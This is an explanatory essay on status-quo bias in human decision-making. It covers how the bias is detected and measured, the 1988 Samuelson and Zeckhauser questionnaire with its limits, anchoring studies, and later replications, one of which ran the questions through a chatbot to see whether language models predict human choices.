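# Status-quo bias in human choice and what makes it stronger or weaker

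## What status-quo bias is and how it can be detected

Status-quo bias is the tendency to choose an option more often because it is the current state of affairs. A question about an inheritance illustrates this. A keen reader of the financial pages, who has never had much to invest, inherits a large sum from a great-uncle and has four ways to invest it. Shares in Company A carry moderate risk, with a 50% chance of rising by 30% over a year, a 20% chance of staying the same and a 30% chance of falling by 20%. Shares in a high-risk company have a 40% chance of doubling, a 30% chance of staying the same and a 30% chance of falling by 40%. Treasury securities pay an almost certain 9%. Municipal bonds pay 6%, tax-free.

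Now suppose the great-uncle leaves a portfolio instead of cash, and shares in Company A already make up a significant part of it. The heir can keep the portfolio as it is or move into one of the other three investments, and the taxes and broker's fees for moving are insignificant. The odds and returns are the same as before.

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) asked students how they would invest an inheritance, with each student seeing only one version of the question. When the inheritance came as cash, 32% chose Company A. When the portfolio already held Company A, 39% chose to keep it. In the three versions where the portfolio already held one of the other investments, only 29% switched to Company A.

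The question about cash is a neutral version, in which no option is marked as current or as the default. The question about the portfolio is a status-quo version, which describes one option as current and the others as changes from it. The status quo is the option that people keep if they leave things as they are or repeat an earlier choice, here the holding in Company A. A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. In the story Company A is both, since an heir who did nothing would go on owning it, but the questionnaire had no default because every student had to tick a box. There can also be a default without a status quo. Someone opening a first bank account has no earlier account to keep, yet the form may arrive with the box for paper statements already ticked.

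Researchers can run this test without knowing which investment is best. On average, Company A returns 9%, the same as the Treasury securities but with more risk. The high-risk company returns 28% on average but loses heavily three times in ten. A tax-free 6% beats a taxed 9% only for someone whose tax rate is above a third. Sensible people will choose differently, but if the groups that see the two versions are alike, about the same share of each should want Company A. A higher share in the group that already owns it points to the status quo as the cause.

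A preference for the status quo counts as status-quo bias only if the person prefers the option because it is the status quo. To check this in a single case, Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, suggests asking whether the person would still prefer the option after learning that it was not the status quo. If so, the preference probably rests on something else. Nebel also notes that what counts as the status quo depends on which feature is considered. When the Coca-Cola Company changed its formula in 1985, a loyal customer could keep the brand or look for the old taste, but could no longer have both in one can.

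### What the bias is easily confused with

Inertia means staying with an earlier choice for whatever reason. An outsider can see it when people renew the same insurance policy or return to the same holiday town, but status-quo bias is only one possible cause. Another is stable preference. A man who has bought the same coffee for ten years may like it best and would choose it even if all the packets were unfamiliar.

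Staying with the current option can be sensible even for someone who would choose differently if starting afresh. The most obvious reason is switching costs. Suppose a tenant who is moving out in a year could save $40 by changing electricity plan, but would pay $60 to avoid an afternoon of forms. That tenant should stay on the current plan. Samuelson and Zeckhauser find the same logic in whole societies, which keep an inferior typewriter keyboard or a clumsy system of measurement because switching costs are so high.

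Uncertainty is another reason to stay with the current option. People know their present job but can only guess at others, and finding out more takes time. A reasonable rule is to look around only when the current option is not good enough. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a model by the economist Richard Schmalensee in which two brands look identical before purchase and each may turn out reliable or faulty. Buyers start with either one and keep it if it works. If each brand works for nine buyers in ten, 90% of buyers stay with their first brand indefinitely, although none of them had any reason to prefer it at the start. Anyone who looked only at repeat purchases would see strong brand loyalty.

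Sticking with an earlier choice can also be reasonable because comparing options takes effort, so it can make sense to do it once and repeat the answer until circumstances change. Nebel gives the example of cycling the same route to a place every time, though it may not be the shortest, because rethinking the route before each trip would be tiresome. Even people who have forgotten why they chose something may reasonably assume that they had their reasons. They may assume the same of others. For example, an heir who knows nothing about Company A might take the great-uncle's holding as a hint that the shares are sound.

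Nebel uses the term "status-quo bias" without implying irrationality, and argues that a preference for valuable things that already exist can be fully rational. For cases where there is only one person's opinion to examine, Nebel describes the Reversal Test, which two other philosophers, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposed in 2006 with technologies that would raise human intelligence in mind. The test is to check whether someone who opposes raising some quantity would welcome lowering it. A person who opposes both changes implies that the present level is about the best possible, and should have a reason for thinking so. Switching costs or uncertainty may provide one. If there seems to be no such reason, it is fair to suspect irrational bias, but the test is a fallible guide and doesn't define what counts as bias.

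Omission bias is the hardest of the four to tell apart from status-quo bias. It is a preference for doing nothing over acting, whether or not doing nothing preserves the status quo. Baron and Ritov (1994) point out in *Reference points and omission bias* that in the usual studies, keeping the status quo takes no action and leaving it does, so a dislike of acting leads to the same choices as an attachment to the present state of things. Researchers can separate the two with a case where keeping things as they are takes effort. For example, if a magazine subscription lapses unless the reader renews it, omission bias favors letting it lapse and status-quo bias favors renewing. Researchers can also write a question in which both options require action, so omission bias can't favor either one. Or they can remove the status quo by making both outcomes new and letting one of them come about through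 inaction.

Loss aversion, giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, is one proposed explanation of why the bias exists, so it is not one of these rivals.

### Why staying put proves nothing by itself

Suppose an insurer finds that 90 of every 100 customers renew each year. Any of the reasons described so far could explain this. Customers may like the policy, dread the paperwork, or never have read the renewal letter. To detect bias, the insurer needs to compare the renewal rate with the share of similar people who would choose the policy if they did not already have it. If that share is also 90%, there is no sign of bias, but if it is 50%, something about already holding the policy is making people keep it.

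Conversely, status-quo bias can be present even when most people leave. If 30 of 100 customers keep a plan that only 10 in 100 would choose fresh, current customers are biased toward keeping it. The rate of staying therefore can't show on its own whether there is bias. Researchers can't observe the same person choosing both with and without a history, so they need a comparison group. There are four common ways of getting one.

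### Four designs

The inheritance question uses the simplest method of detecting the bias. Researchers present the same options with and without a status-quo label, ideally assigning people to versions at random. Each option then appears in three positions: unlabelled, as the status quo, and as an alternative to another status quo. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) call the comparison between the status-quo and unlabelled positions the stricter test. The gap between the status-quo and alternative positions is usually wider because it includes both what an option gains from the label and what it loses when another option has it.

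Because only the version differs, this design is good at showing cause. But the answers are hypothetical, and readers fill in details that the question leaves out. Xiao and colleagues note that someone who reads about leaving one college job for another may think of the move and the friends left behind, even if the question mentions neither. Layout can also affect answers. The 1988 questionnaire always listed the status quo first, which might have helped it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser shuffled the other options, and all the options in the neutral versions, and found that order made no difference in those cases.

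A second approach lets people create their own status quo. For example, shopkeepers could order either a large or a small stock in each of two years, with a forecast before each order. Half would get a good forecast and then a bad one, and the other half would get the reverse. Researchers would then compare first-year orders under a good forecast with second-year orders under a good forecast that follows a bad one. If fewer shopkeepers order a large stock in the second case, their small order the year before seems to have held them back. The share who repeat their order doesn't measure the bias, because some shopkeepers would want a large stock whatever the forecast.

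This design is closer to real life, where most people chose their own status quo at some point. But past experience can affect choices by giving people information, as well as through habit. Samuelson and Zeckhauser, who used the design, note that after a bad year people may order cautiously because they have less trust in a good forecast. To reduce this problem, they told participants that the earlier forecast had been about right. The design also fails if the forecasts don't change what people want, because then both groups start from the same first order.

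Researchers can also look for the bias in records of real choices by comparing newcomers with people who chose earlier. An employee who joins a company this year picks a health plan from the same menu as a colleague who joined ten years ago, but has no old plan to keep. If long-standing staff hold the old plan far more often than newcomers choose it, they are staying for some reason other than the plan's present appeal. These choices have real stakes, but the groups are not randomly assigned, so researchers at least have to compare people of the same age. The plans' appeal must also have changed over the years, because otherwise old and new staff will choose alike whether or not they are biased. The comparison cannot remove switching costs. Changing plans may mean changing doctors, which is less of a concern for newcomers, so the gap measures inertia that may be only partly due to bias.

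The last design changes the default. A researcher who controls a form randomly assigns which option takes effect if the person does nothing. The default effect is the difference this makes to how often people end up with an option. Random assignment shows that the default caused the difference, and the choice can involve real money, but the reason for the effect is less clear. People may be attached to the default, dislike acting, read the default as a recommendation, or find the form too long. Someone who never opened the letter is also counted as choosing the default. Many defaults come from a law or an employer that sets one for everybody at once, so researchers have to compare places or years, which also differ in other ways.

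### Measuring the gap

Each of these designs can produce two percentages, which researchers commonly compare in three ways. Suppose 60% of people choose an option when it is the status quo, and 40% choose it when its rival is the status quo.

The gap is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points. The odds ratio is the odds of choosing the option in one group divided by the odds in the other. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the first group and 40 to 60, or about 0.67, in the second, so the odds ratio is 2.25. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

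Cohen's h first puts each proportion through a transformation and then subtracts:

h = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂)

With angles in radians, the first term is 2·arcsin(√0.6) = 1.772 and the second is 2·arcsin(√0.4) = 1.369, so h is about 0.40. By convention, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the same difference in percentage points gives a larger h there. For example, a rise from 45% to 55% gives an h of 0.20, while a rise from 2% to 12% gives 0.42.

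It also makes random error easy to judge, since the standard error of h is roughly √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. For the inheritance question, the 39% is 7 students out of 18 and the 32% is 9 out of 28. The gap is 7 points, with an odds ratio of 1.34 and an h of 0.14, and the standard error of h is 0.30. One student choosing differently would move the 39% by more than five points. The difference is in the expected direction, but on its own it could easily be due to chance.

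The number of options complicates this. Suppose the options are equally popular in the neutral version, and making one of them the status quo raises its share by ten percentage points, taken evenly from the others.

| | Neutral version | As the status quo | As an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Four options | 25% | 35% | 21.7% |

With either two or four options, the status quo's share is ten points higher than in the neutral version. That is a fifth more choosers with two options and two fifths more with four, though Cohen's h is nearly the same, at 0.20 and 0.22. Measured against the alternative position, the gap is larger with two options (20 points, h = 0.40) than with four (13 points, h = 0.30), because with four the loss is spread over three rivals and each gives up only a little. Anyone who claims that the bias grows with the number of options therefore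 has to specify the comparison and the measure.

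## The 1988 questionnaire that named the bias

The inheritance question comes from a questionnaire that Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave to 486 students. More than three-quarters were first-year MBA students, and the rest were final-year business undergraduates at Boston University or students of public policy and administration at Harvard. They filled it in during an economics class in 20 to 25 minutes, which was just enough time. Nobody earned or lost money based on their answers.

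Six of the questions offered a short list of options. Students divided a budget between safer cars and safer highways, invested the inheritance, and chose a price at which to offer mattresses to the Army. They also picked a college teaching job, a plan for adding prison places, and the color of a new Volvo. Each student answered only one version of each question.

The questionnaire established a status quo by changing the story around a choice. In the neutral version of the Volvo question, a buyer has been on a waiting list for two months, and the dealer calls to say that four suitable cars have arrived, each in a different color. In one status-quo version, the dealer called two days ago about a red car. The buyer has arranged the financing, comes to collect the car, and finds that three others arrived that morning.

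Samuelson and Zeckhauser also varied the number of options. With all four options, a question had five versions, one neutral and one with each option as the status quo. With three options it had four versions. They also split the four options into two pairs, each with a neutral version and two status-quo versions, which added six more. Every question therefore had fifteen versions, and the 486 students averaged about 32 per version, though some groups had only 17.

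### What the students chose

These are some of the results from the four-option versions. The first column gives each option's share when it was the status quo, and the last gives its share when one of the other three was.

| Option | As the status quo | Neutral version | As an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job on the East Coast | 65% (13 of 20) | 52% (24 of 46) | 29% (33 of 114) |
| Red car | 53% (24 of 45) | 22% (5 of 23) | 15% (20 of 134) |
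| Tan car | 13% (5 of 38) | 9% (2 of 23) | 2% (3 of 141) |
| Army bid of $115,000 | 76% (41 of 54) | 58% (18 of 31) | 45% (63 of 140) |
| 70% of the budget for car safety | 52% (25 of 48) | 18% (5 of 28) | 16% (13 of 80) |
| Prison for 2,000 in a densely settled area | 34% (10 of 29) | 27% (6 of 22) | 33% (21 of 63) |

The options differ greatly in popularity. Hardly anyone chose a tan Volvo, while the $115,000 bid won easily in every position. But most options drew their largest share as the status quo, a smaller one in the neutral version and the smallest as an alternative. That order held for 16 of the 24 options in the two-option versions, 13 of 18 with three options and 17 of 24 with four. In total, it held for 46 of 66 options, compared with about 11 expected if the label had no effect, since any particular order of three shares should occur about one time in six.

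In the questions with four options, all 24 options had a larger share as the status quo than as a neutral option or an alternative, so the result is more regular than it looks from the count of 17. In the seven exceptions, the option's neutral share was slightly below its share as an alternative, as happened with the large prison.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested whether a larger share of people chose each option when it was the status quo than when it was an alternative. They made 54 such comparisons, counting the two options in a two-option question as one because anyone who doesn't keep option A takes option B. The share was higher under the status quo in 50 of the 54, and the difference was significant at the 10% level in 31. Chance alone would produce about five significant results.

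The groups were too small for the score of 31 out of 54 to mean much either way. Xiao and colleagues calculated the statistical power of 16 of the four-option tests, meaning the chance that a test would detect a difference as large as the one observed. Power averaged 57% and ranged from 8% to over 99%, though they caution against relying too heavily on power calculated after the fact. They estimate that the tests could detect a difference at least four times in five only if its Cohen's h was about 0.58 or more, which is medium to large, so they would often have missed a true but modest bias. With such small groups, the most striking rows, such as the red car, may also overstate the effect, since chance probably helped whichever options came out on top.

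### What else the versions changed

The questionnaire's most obvious flaw is that it always listed the status quo first, which Samuelson and Zeckhauser did to make clear to students which option was current. They shuffled the other options, but this could not show whether people favor the first option because of its position, since the status quo never moved and the neutral versions used a two-by-two grid instead of a list. Xiao and colleagues later randomized the order of all the options and still found the bias in three of the four questions they repeated.

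The stories also differed in more than the label. In the neutral Army question, students saw four possible bids and each one's chance of winning. The status-quo version added that the company usually sets its price 15% above cost, which made $115,000 the status quo but also gave students a hint about what had worked before. The neutral job question was about a new graduate with four offers, while the status-quo version was about an assistant professor who already had a post and might have to leave it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser concede that a student could sensibly have kept the current safety budget, or the current prison, assuming somebody had chosen it for good reason.

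Samuelson and Zeckhauser tried to rule out switching costs. After colleagues raised the point at seminars, they rewrote the inheritance, Army and Volvo questions for some of the students so that changing looked as easy as possible. In the rewritten Volvo question, for example, the buyer has only spoken to the dealer by phone and can have any of the four cars the next day. Answers to the old and new wordings did not differ significantly, so the researchers pooled them. Because the groups were small, this shows only that switching costs were not the main cause.

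Another objection is that the students had nothing at stake. Samuelson and Zeckhauser reply that the bias should be stronger outside the classroom. A student who reads that the Company A shares are already in the portfolio has no history with them. Real investors may have defended a choice to their family, lived with it for years, or never noticed that there was anything to decide, whereas the questionnaire always spelled out the alternatives. When the students discussed the results afterwards, most accepted that the group had shown the bias but were a little skeptical that they had shown it themselves. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's reply is reasonable, but a questionnaire can't confirm what people would do in real choices. To test that, they turned to records of the health plans and pension funds that university staff had chosen.

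### A straight line through the results

To sum up the size of the bias in a single measure, Samuelson and Zeckhauser assumed that an option's share as the status quo (SQ) and its share as an alternative to the status quo (ASQ) each depend on its neutral share (NEUT) in a straight line:

SQ = a + b·NEUT

ASQ = c + d·NEUT

The four numbers a, b, c and d can't take just any values, because every student has to choose something and the shares must add up to 1. Take two options, and make the first one the status quo. Its share plus the share of the second option, which is now the alternative, must come to 1. Since the two neutral shares also add up to 1, the second option's neutral share is 1 − NEUT₁, so:

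SQ₁ + ASQ₂ = a + b·NEUT₁ + c + d·(1 − NEUT₁) = (a + c + d) + (b − d)·NEUT₁ = 1

This has to be true however popular the first option is, so the NEUT₁ term must vanish. That requires b = d, which means the two lines have the same slope, and leaves a + c + d = 1. With three options there are two alternatives, so the condition becomes a + 2c + d = 1, and with four it is a + 3c + d = 1.

They then fitted the lines to all 66 options together. The slope came out at 0.83, the starting value a at 0.177 and c at −0.0065, which is indistinguishable from zero. They rounded this to:

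SQ = .17 + .83·NEUT

ASQ = .83·NEUT

With c at zero, the condition is a + d = 1 for any number of options, and .17 and .83 meet it. The equations describe what would happen if 17 people in every 100 kept the status quo whatever it was and the other 83 chose as they would have without one. The data don't show that people divide into two such groups, though, and a mild pull on everyone toward the status quo could produce the same totals.

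Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a gap of 17 percentage points between the two positions, for popular and unpopular options alike. The gain over the neutral version is different:

SQ − NEUT = .17 − .17·NEUT = .17·(1 − NEUT)

The less popular an option is, the more it gains from the status quo label. An option with a neutral share of 5% would rise to 21%, and one with 50% would rise to 58.5%. One with 80% would rise only to 83.4%, because most people who might be swayed by the label want that option anyway.

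The two-option results fit this well. In six pairs, fewer than 35% of people chose the weaker option when neither option was the status quo. Making an option the status quo raised its share by an average of 18 percentage points for the weaker options and 3 for the stronger ones. Much of the difference comes from one West Coast job, whose share rose from 26% to 79%, but the weaker options still gained more when that job is excluded.

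The four-option results fit the equation less well. Five options there had neutral shares below 10%, and the equation predicts that each would gain about 16 points, but they gained between 4 and 10. The three options with neutral shares above half gained between 13 and 24 points, against a predicted 7 or 8. The unpopular options still gained most in relative terms. Their shares grew by at least half, and one grew more than fivefold, while the popular options' shares grew by a quarter to a half. But the unpopular options' neutral shares rest on only one, two or three students each. The claim that unpopular options gain most therefore holds in relative terms, but in percentage points it depends on which versions are considered.

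### Does the bias grow with the number of options?

Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrate their equations with an election, which they offer as a metaphor, not a theory of voting. Two candidates would each get half the vote if neither held office. If one of them does, that candidate's share, using the unrounded starting value, is .177 + .83 × .50 = .592, a win by 59% to 41%. An officeholder would win even with a neutral share (the share expected if neither candidate held office) just above 39%, which is the solution to .177 + .83·NEUT = .50.

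Four equally popular candidates would each get 25% in a neutral race. If one of them holds the office, that candidate gets .177 + .83 × .25 = .385, or 38.5%, and the three challengers get 20.5% each. If the challengers always split the remaining votes evenly, the officeholder needs just over a quarter of the vote to come first, which takes a neutral share of only about 9%.

From this, Samuelson and Zeckhauser conclude that the relative bias grows with the number of options. The officeholder leads each challenger by 18 points in both races, but the ratio of their vote shares rises from less than one and a half (59% to 41%) to nearly two (38.5% to 20.5%).

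The same thing shows up in the students' answers. These are the average shares over the six questions, with every option counting equally:

| Number of options | Neutral version | As the status quo | As an alternative | Gap in points | Cohen's h | Status quo share ÷ neutral share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 60% | 40% | 20 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| Three | 33% | 43% | 27% | 16 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
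| Four | 25% | 39% | 21% | 18 | 0.40 | 1.6 |

The last column rises with the number of options, but the gap and Cohen's h do not. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser let the lines differ for two, three and four options, none of the differences came close to significance. So their data support a single bias of about 17 points, and the growth in the last column is a result of arithmetic. That growth may still matter in practice, because a company that leads each of three small rivals by 17 points dominates its market in a way that a company with the same lead over one rival doesn't.

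The raw share of people who keep the status quo can mislead. In the abstract of *Uncovering context-induced status quo effects in choice experiments*, Oehlmann, Meyerhoff and colleagues report that people chose the status quo less often when a survey offered more alternatives. This need not contradict the 1988 claim, because the 1988 equations also give a falling share, from 59% with two equally popular options to 38.5% with four.

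The published standard error of about 2 points also understates the uncertainty around the 17 points from the fitted lines. The calculation treated the 66 options as separate pieces of evidence, but each student answered all six questions, and each pair counts the same people twice. The 17 points are an average over very different questions. With two options, the gap was 59 points for one pair of jobs, but 12 points in the opposite direction for the choice between a tan and a white car.

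### A number to start from

The seventh question asked students to divide a water supply rather than choose from a short list of plans. They were to imagine themselves as a newly appointed water commissioner in a drought, with 450,000 acre-feet to share between a town and its farmers (an acre-foot would cover an acre of land to a depth of one foot). The town's 35,000 residents wanted 260,000 acre-feet, and the farmers needed more than 350,000. Students also read how much the previous commissioner had given the town in the last drought, three years earlier. This figure was 100,000 acre-feet for one group, 200,000 for another and 300,000 for the third, and the question was otherwise identical.

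The town's average allocation was 153,000 acre-feet in the first group, 183,000 in the second and 200,000 in the third. (The published percentages for the second group give an average nearer 190,000, but the order of the groups is the same.) A difference of 200,000 in the last commissioner's allocation moved the average by just under 50,000, about a quarter as much.

About a quarter of these students gave the town exactly what the last commissioner had given. Most of them were in the group that read 200,000, where 48% chose that amount, but 46% of the group that read 300,000 also chose 200,000. Only 21% of the group that read 100,000 chose that amount. Only 6% of the group that read 300,000 chose 300,000, which is unsurprising because the town had asked for less. Yet 26% of that group gave 250,000 or more, compared with 7% of the group that read 100,000. The old figure seems to have moved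 students' choices toward it, even though most didn't choose it exactly.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser call this anchoring, meaning that people start from a number they have been given, adjust it in light of the facts, and stop too soon. They consider it the best explanation of status-quo bias in general, with the current option serving as the anchor even when no number is involved. But the water question can't show whether anchoring is the cause, because a new commissioner has good reason to think the old allocation reflects what is fair or workable, and that reasoning would also lead to an answer closer to it.

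Bernecker (2014), in *Is Status Quo Bias Explained by Anchoring?*, tried to separate the two explanations by using a number that could not carry any such information. Almost 700 people in an online panel representative of the German population said how many euros per person the state should spend each year on the performing arts. One group got no figure. A second group learned that the state spent about 33 euros and said whether it should spend less, the same or more. The third group typed in the last two digits of their own phone number and said whether the state should spend less than that many euros, exactly that many, or more. People in the second and third groups who wanted a different amount then named their own.

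Phone digits influenced how much people wanted to spend on arts funding, even though the digits were irrelevant to the question. The fifth of people with the lowest digits wanted to spend 22 euros on average, and the fifth with the highest wanted to spend 72. The correlation between digits and answers was 0.39, and it was 0.37 among university students who answered on paper in class.

Bernecker then compared how many people stayed near their number. With "near" defined as within 30%, 56% of those who knew the real figure stayed near 33 euros, compared with 6% of those who had no figure. In the phone group, 31% stayed near their own digits. Knowing the real figure therefore added 50 percentage points, and a meaningless number added 25, or half as much. That fraction ranges from 30% to 62%, depending on how "near" is defined. Bernecker concludes that anchoring alone can produce about half of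 the status-quo effect, but does not claim that it causes half, because the effects of different causes may not simply add up.

Even the full effect in this survey is probably not all bias. When people were given no figure, their answers ran from 0 to 699 euros, so many evidently had no idea what a normal amount would be. Telling people that the state spends 33 euros gave them an idea, and no one then wanted more than 75. Some of the clustering around 33 therefore came from people learning the scale. People could learn nothing about spending from the phone digits, which makes the digits cleaner evidence that a number can influence people's answers for no good reason.

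It is less clear how the old water allocation influences people's choices. According to *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, there is no evidence for the account that the 1988 paper relied on, in which people start at the anchor and adjust from it in one direction. This dispute is about the mental process, not whether the old allocation affects choices.

### The price of moving office

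The eighth question asked students to imagine running a small consulting firm whose lease was about to end. An older building was 15 minutes from home, 10 from a cluster of clients and 30 from the airport. A new one, with 10% more space, was 5 minutes from home, 15 from the clients and 20 from the airport. One group of 58 imagined renting in the old building and gave the largest rent increase they would accept to move to the new one. Another group of 75 imagined renting in the new building and gave the smallest rent cut for which they would move to the old one.

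Both groups were pricing the same difference between two offices. Their answers need converting to a common base, because an increase is a percentage of the lower rent and a cut is a percentage of the higher one. If the new office is worth 25% more than the old one, the old one is worth 20% less than the new one. In general, an increase of x corresponds to a cut of x/(1 + x).

After this conversion, people in the old building valued the difference at 10.1% of the rent on average, and people in the new building valued it at 22.4%. Only 14% of those in the new building would have moved for a rent cut of 10% or less, whereas 57% of those in the old one would have paid at most 10% more to move. Samuelson and Zeckhauser take the midpoint of the two averages, 16.25%, as the true value of the difference. Each group's average is about 6 points from the midpoint, in the direction that favors staying.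 They call this gap, which is 37.8% of the true value, the status-quo cost of moving.

The ordinary trouble of moving would produce the same pattern. Suppose people consider that trouble equivalent to 6% of the rent. Those in the old building would then subtract 6 points from what they would pay for the new office, and those in the new building would add 6 points to the compensation they wanted. The question said that the new landlord would pay the moving costs (23 students read a version without this promise), but a landlord can't pay for lost days or for telling every client the new address. The office question shows that people wanted to be paid for moving, but it leaves open how much of that was bias.

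### When the earlier choice is one's own

In all the earlier questions, the scenario set the status quo. In the second part of the questionnaire, the students created it themselves by choosing how many aircraft a small Chicago airline should lease for the coming year. After handing in that sheet, they received a second one and chose again for the year after, when they could change the lease at no cost. Half got a good economic forecast and then a bad one, and the other half got the reverse.

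Like the shopkeepers' two orders, these choices reveal bias only if the first one shifts the second. It is not enough that 79% of one group and 86% of the other leased the same fleet twice in the first version of the task. Biased students would lease fewer large fleets on a good forecast if a bad year came first, and more on a bad forecast if a good year came first. Samuelson and Zeckhauser ran four versions, with these shares choosing a large fleet:

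| Version (students) | Good forecast, first year | Good forecast, after a bad year | Bad forecast, first year | Bad forecast, after a good year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (51) | 64% | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| 2 (95) | 74% | 37% | 34% | 49% |
| 3 (48) | 58% | 69% | 66% | 58% |
| 4 (125) | 87% | 66% | 62% | 79% |

Version 1 offered the same two fleets in both years, either six 100-seat aircraft or those six plus four 150-seat aircraft. Both differences are in the direction status-quo bias predicts, but neither is close to significant (p = .60 and .35), and 51 students were too few to make significance likely.

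Version 2 began with the same two fleets and offered four in the second year, two small and two large, with extra advertising attached to one of the large ones. The share choosing a large fleet on a good forecast halved after a bad year, from 74% to 37% (p = .001). The other difference, from 34% to 49%, was weaker (p = .15). Because the menu changed along with the history, the new small fleet may have attracted people for its own sake. But a menu effect alone should have moved both shares in the same direction, and one fell by 37 points while the other rose by 15. If the two influences add together, the earlier choice shifted the result by about 26 points and the new menu lowered the share of large fleets by about 11.

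In version 3 both differences were the opposite of what was predicted, though neither was significant. The first-year choice was between four 150-seat aircraft and the full ten with extra advertising. Samuelson and Zeckhauser think the advertising, which students liked even more in bad times than in good, swamped any bias. The results could also reflect attachment to an earlier choice. The test assumes that a bad forecast leads students to choose small fleets, which they then tend to keep. In this version, however, 66% chose a large fleet under the bad forecast, against 58% under the good one. Students who started with a bad year were therefore more likely to have a large fleet already, and in the second year they again leased more large fleets than students who met the good forecast first. With groups of 19 and 29 the differences could also be noise, so version 3 is best treated as a test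 that did not work.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser dropped the advertising from version 4, which they designed to be the cleanest. Students first chose between four large aircraft and the full ten. In the second year they could also choose either of two fleets that differed from these by one aircraft. This time, first and second decisions differed significantly under both forecasts. With a good forecast, 87% leased a large fleet as a first decision and 66% did after a bad year (p = .01). With a bad forecast, 62% leased one as a first decision and 79% did after a good year (p = .05).

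Many students in version 4 responded to the news, but only a little. Of the 87% who leased all ten aircraft in a good first year, about half kept all ten when the forecast turned bad, and more than a third gave up just one. Only about one in eight switched to a small fleet. In the water question, people also moved away from the old figure, but not far.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser conclude that the airline task gives some evidence of the bias, mostly where there were many options. The first claim is fair, but the claim about many options rests on version 1 alone. It was the only version with two options in the second year, and its sample was too small to show an effect of ordinary size. Version 3 had four options and showed no clear evidence of the bias.

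A simpler classroom exercise, which they repeated several times at Boston University, bears on why people might stick with their own choices. Half the class decided whether to launch a new product, and over 90% did because the arguments for it were strong. These students then learned that the first year had gone badly and that the case against the product now looked stronger, and about 60% continued to invest. The other half read the same news but learned that a different group of managers had launched the product, and only about 35% continued.

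Continuing was the status quo for both halves, so the 25-point difference comes from having made the first decision oneself. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give no group sizes for this exercise, which makes the figures rough. But if they are approximately right, the first part of the questionnaire may understate how strongly people hold on to their own choices, because students there inherited every status quo from a story.

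## The same questions asked again in 2021 and 2026

Thousands of papers had cited the 1988 questionnaire, but Xiao and colleagues knew of no published preregistered repeat of it. They estimated the average power of the 1988 tests at only 57%, and ran two preregistered experiments repeating the questionnaire. Preregistration means researchers post their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, so they can't choose afterwards whichever test happens to work.

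The participants were Americans, with an average age of 38, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first experiment, 311 people answered the questions about the safety budget and the color of the Volvo. A year later, 316 people answered the same two questions along with the ones about the inheritance and the college jobs. Everyone chose among four options, and for each question the software picked one of the five versions at random. About 62 people therefore saw each version, whereas some of the four-option groups in 1988 had fewer than 20.

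The software also shuffled the options, so the status quo no longer always came first. Before seeing the options, people had to answer a few questions about the story correctly, and in the status-quo versions they also had to identify the status quo. This kept out people who click without reading, but it may also have made the status quo more prominent than in 1988, when, according to Samuelson and Zeckhauser, many students did not consciously notice how the options were framed.

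The bias was strongest in the safety budget question. In both experiments, participants chose each of the four ways of dividing the money significantly more often when it was the status quo than when it was an alternative. The smallest Cohen's h was 0.44 in the first experiment and 0.46 in the second. In the stricter comparison with the neutral version, three of the four differences were also significant in each experiment.

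The bias was moderate for the college jobs, with h between 0.27 and 0.75 across the four options, and weaker for the investments, with h between 0.16 and 0.47. Compared with the neutral version, h ranged from 0.23 to 0.58 for the jobs and from 0.09 to 0.31 for the investments. Only one of the eight options, a job, passed both tests. Two investments, the moderate-risk and the high-risk company, passed neither.

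The car question mostly failed to replicate. In the first experiment, no color drew a significantly larger share as the status quo than as an alternative. In the second, red did (h = 0.46), but people in the first experiment had chosen red less often when it was the status quo than in the neutral version. Xiao and colleagues also count tan as significant in the second experiment (h = 0.27), although its confidence interval just includes zero. Careless answers can't explain the failure, because the same people showed a clear bias on the budget question.

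In the second experiment, 12 of the 16 options were chosen most often when presented as the status quo and least often when presented as an alternative. In 1988, 11 of the same options showed this pattern, and about three would be expected to by chance. The second experiment's questionnaire contained a mistake, but removing the affected answers made no major difference. Both samples were slightly smaller than the 355 people that Xiao and colleagues later calculated they needed for a 95% chance of detecting a medium effect.

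### The questions in a chat window

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, used a chatbot to ask people three of the four questions, all but the one about the car, and tested whether language models could predict the answers. They recruited people through Prolific, a research recruitment website, and kept 1,100 after removing those who failed checks, already knew the question or had used outside tools. Most lived in Britain and just over a quarter in the United States.

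Each person answered one question with only two options. The budget question offered an even split or a 60 to 40 split in favor of car safety. The investment question offered a moderate-risk company or a high-risk one. The job question offered a very prestigious East Coast college with a fair chance of tenure or a low-prestige West Coast college with a good chance of tenure. Each question had a neutral version and two status-quo versions. The comprehension questions now came after the choice, so they could not draw attention to the status quo beforehand.

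The budget question again showed a strong bias, with an h of 0.78 or 0.79 depending on the conversation that came before it. Of the 137 people who read that the commission currently splits its money evenly, 117 (85%) kept the even split. Of the 110 who read that it spends 60% on cars, 54 (49%) moved to the even split. The order of the options may account for part of this 36-point gap, because both status-quo versions listed the current option first, as the 1988 questionnaire had. But the bias was also strong in 2021, when the order was random.

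For the jobs, Cohen's h was 0.46 or 0.58. The published figures imply that about 70% of people kept the prestigious job if they already had it, and about 45% switched to it if they had the other one.

For the investments, h was 0.08 or 0.04, a negligible bias. The published figures imply that about three in four people chose the same company whichever one they already held. Xiao and colleagues also found no significant difference for these two investments, so the result is less surprising than it looks.

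However, the investment groups differed in their mix of men and women. After one of the two conversations, 45 of the 58 people who held the moderate-risk shares were women, compared with 10 of the 54 who held the high-risk shares. Random assignment would almost never produce such a gap. If women invest more cautiously than men on average, the imbalance should have made the bias look larger, because the people with the safer shares would have wanted them anyway. That supports the near-zero result, but comparing such different groups is still a poor test.
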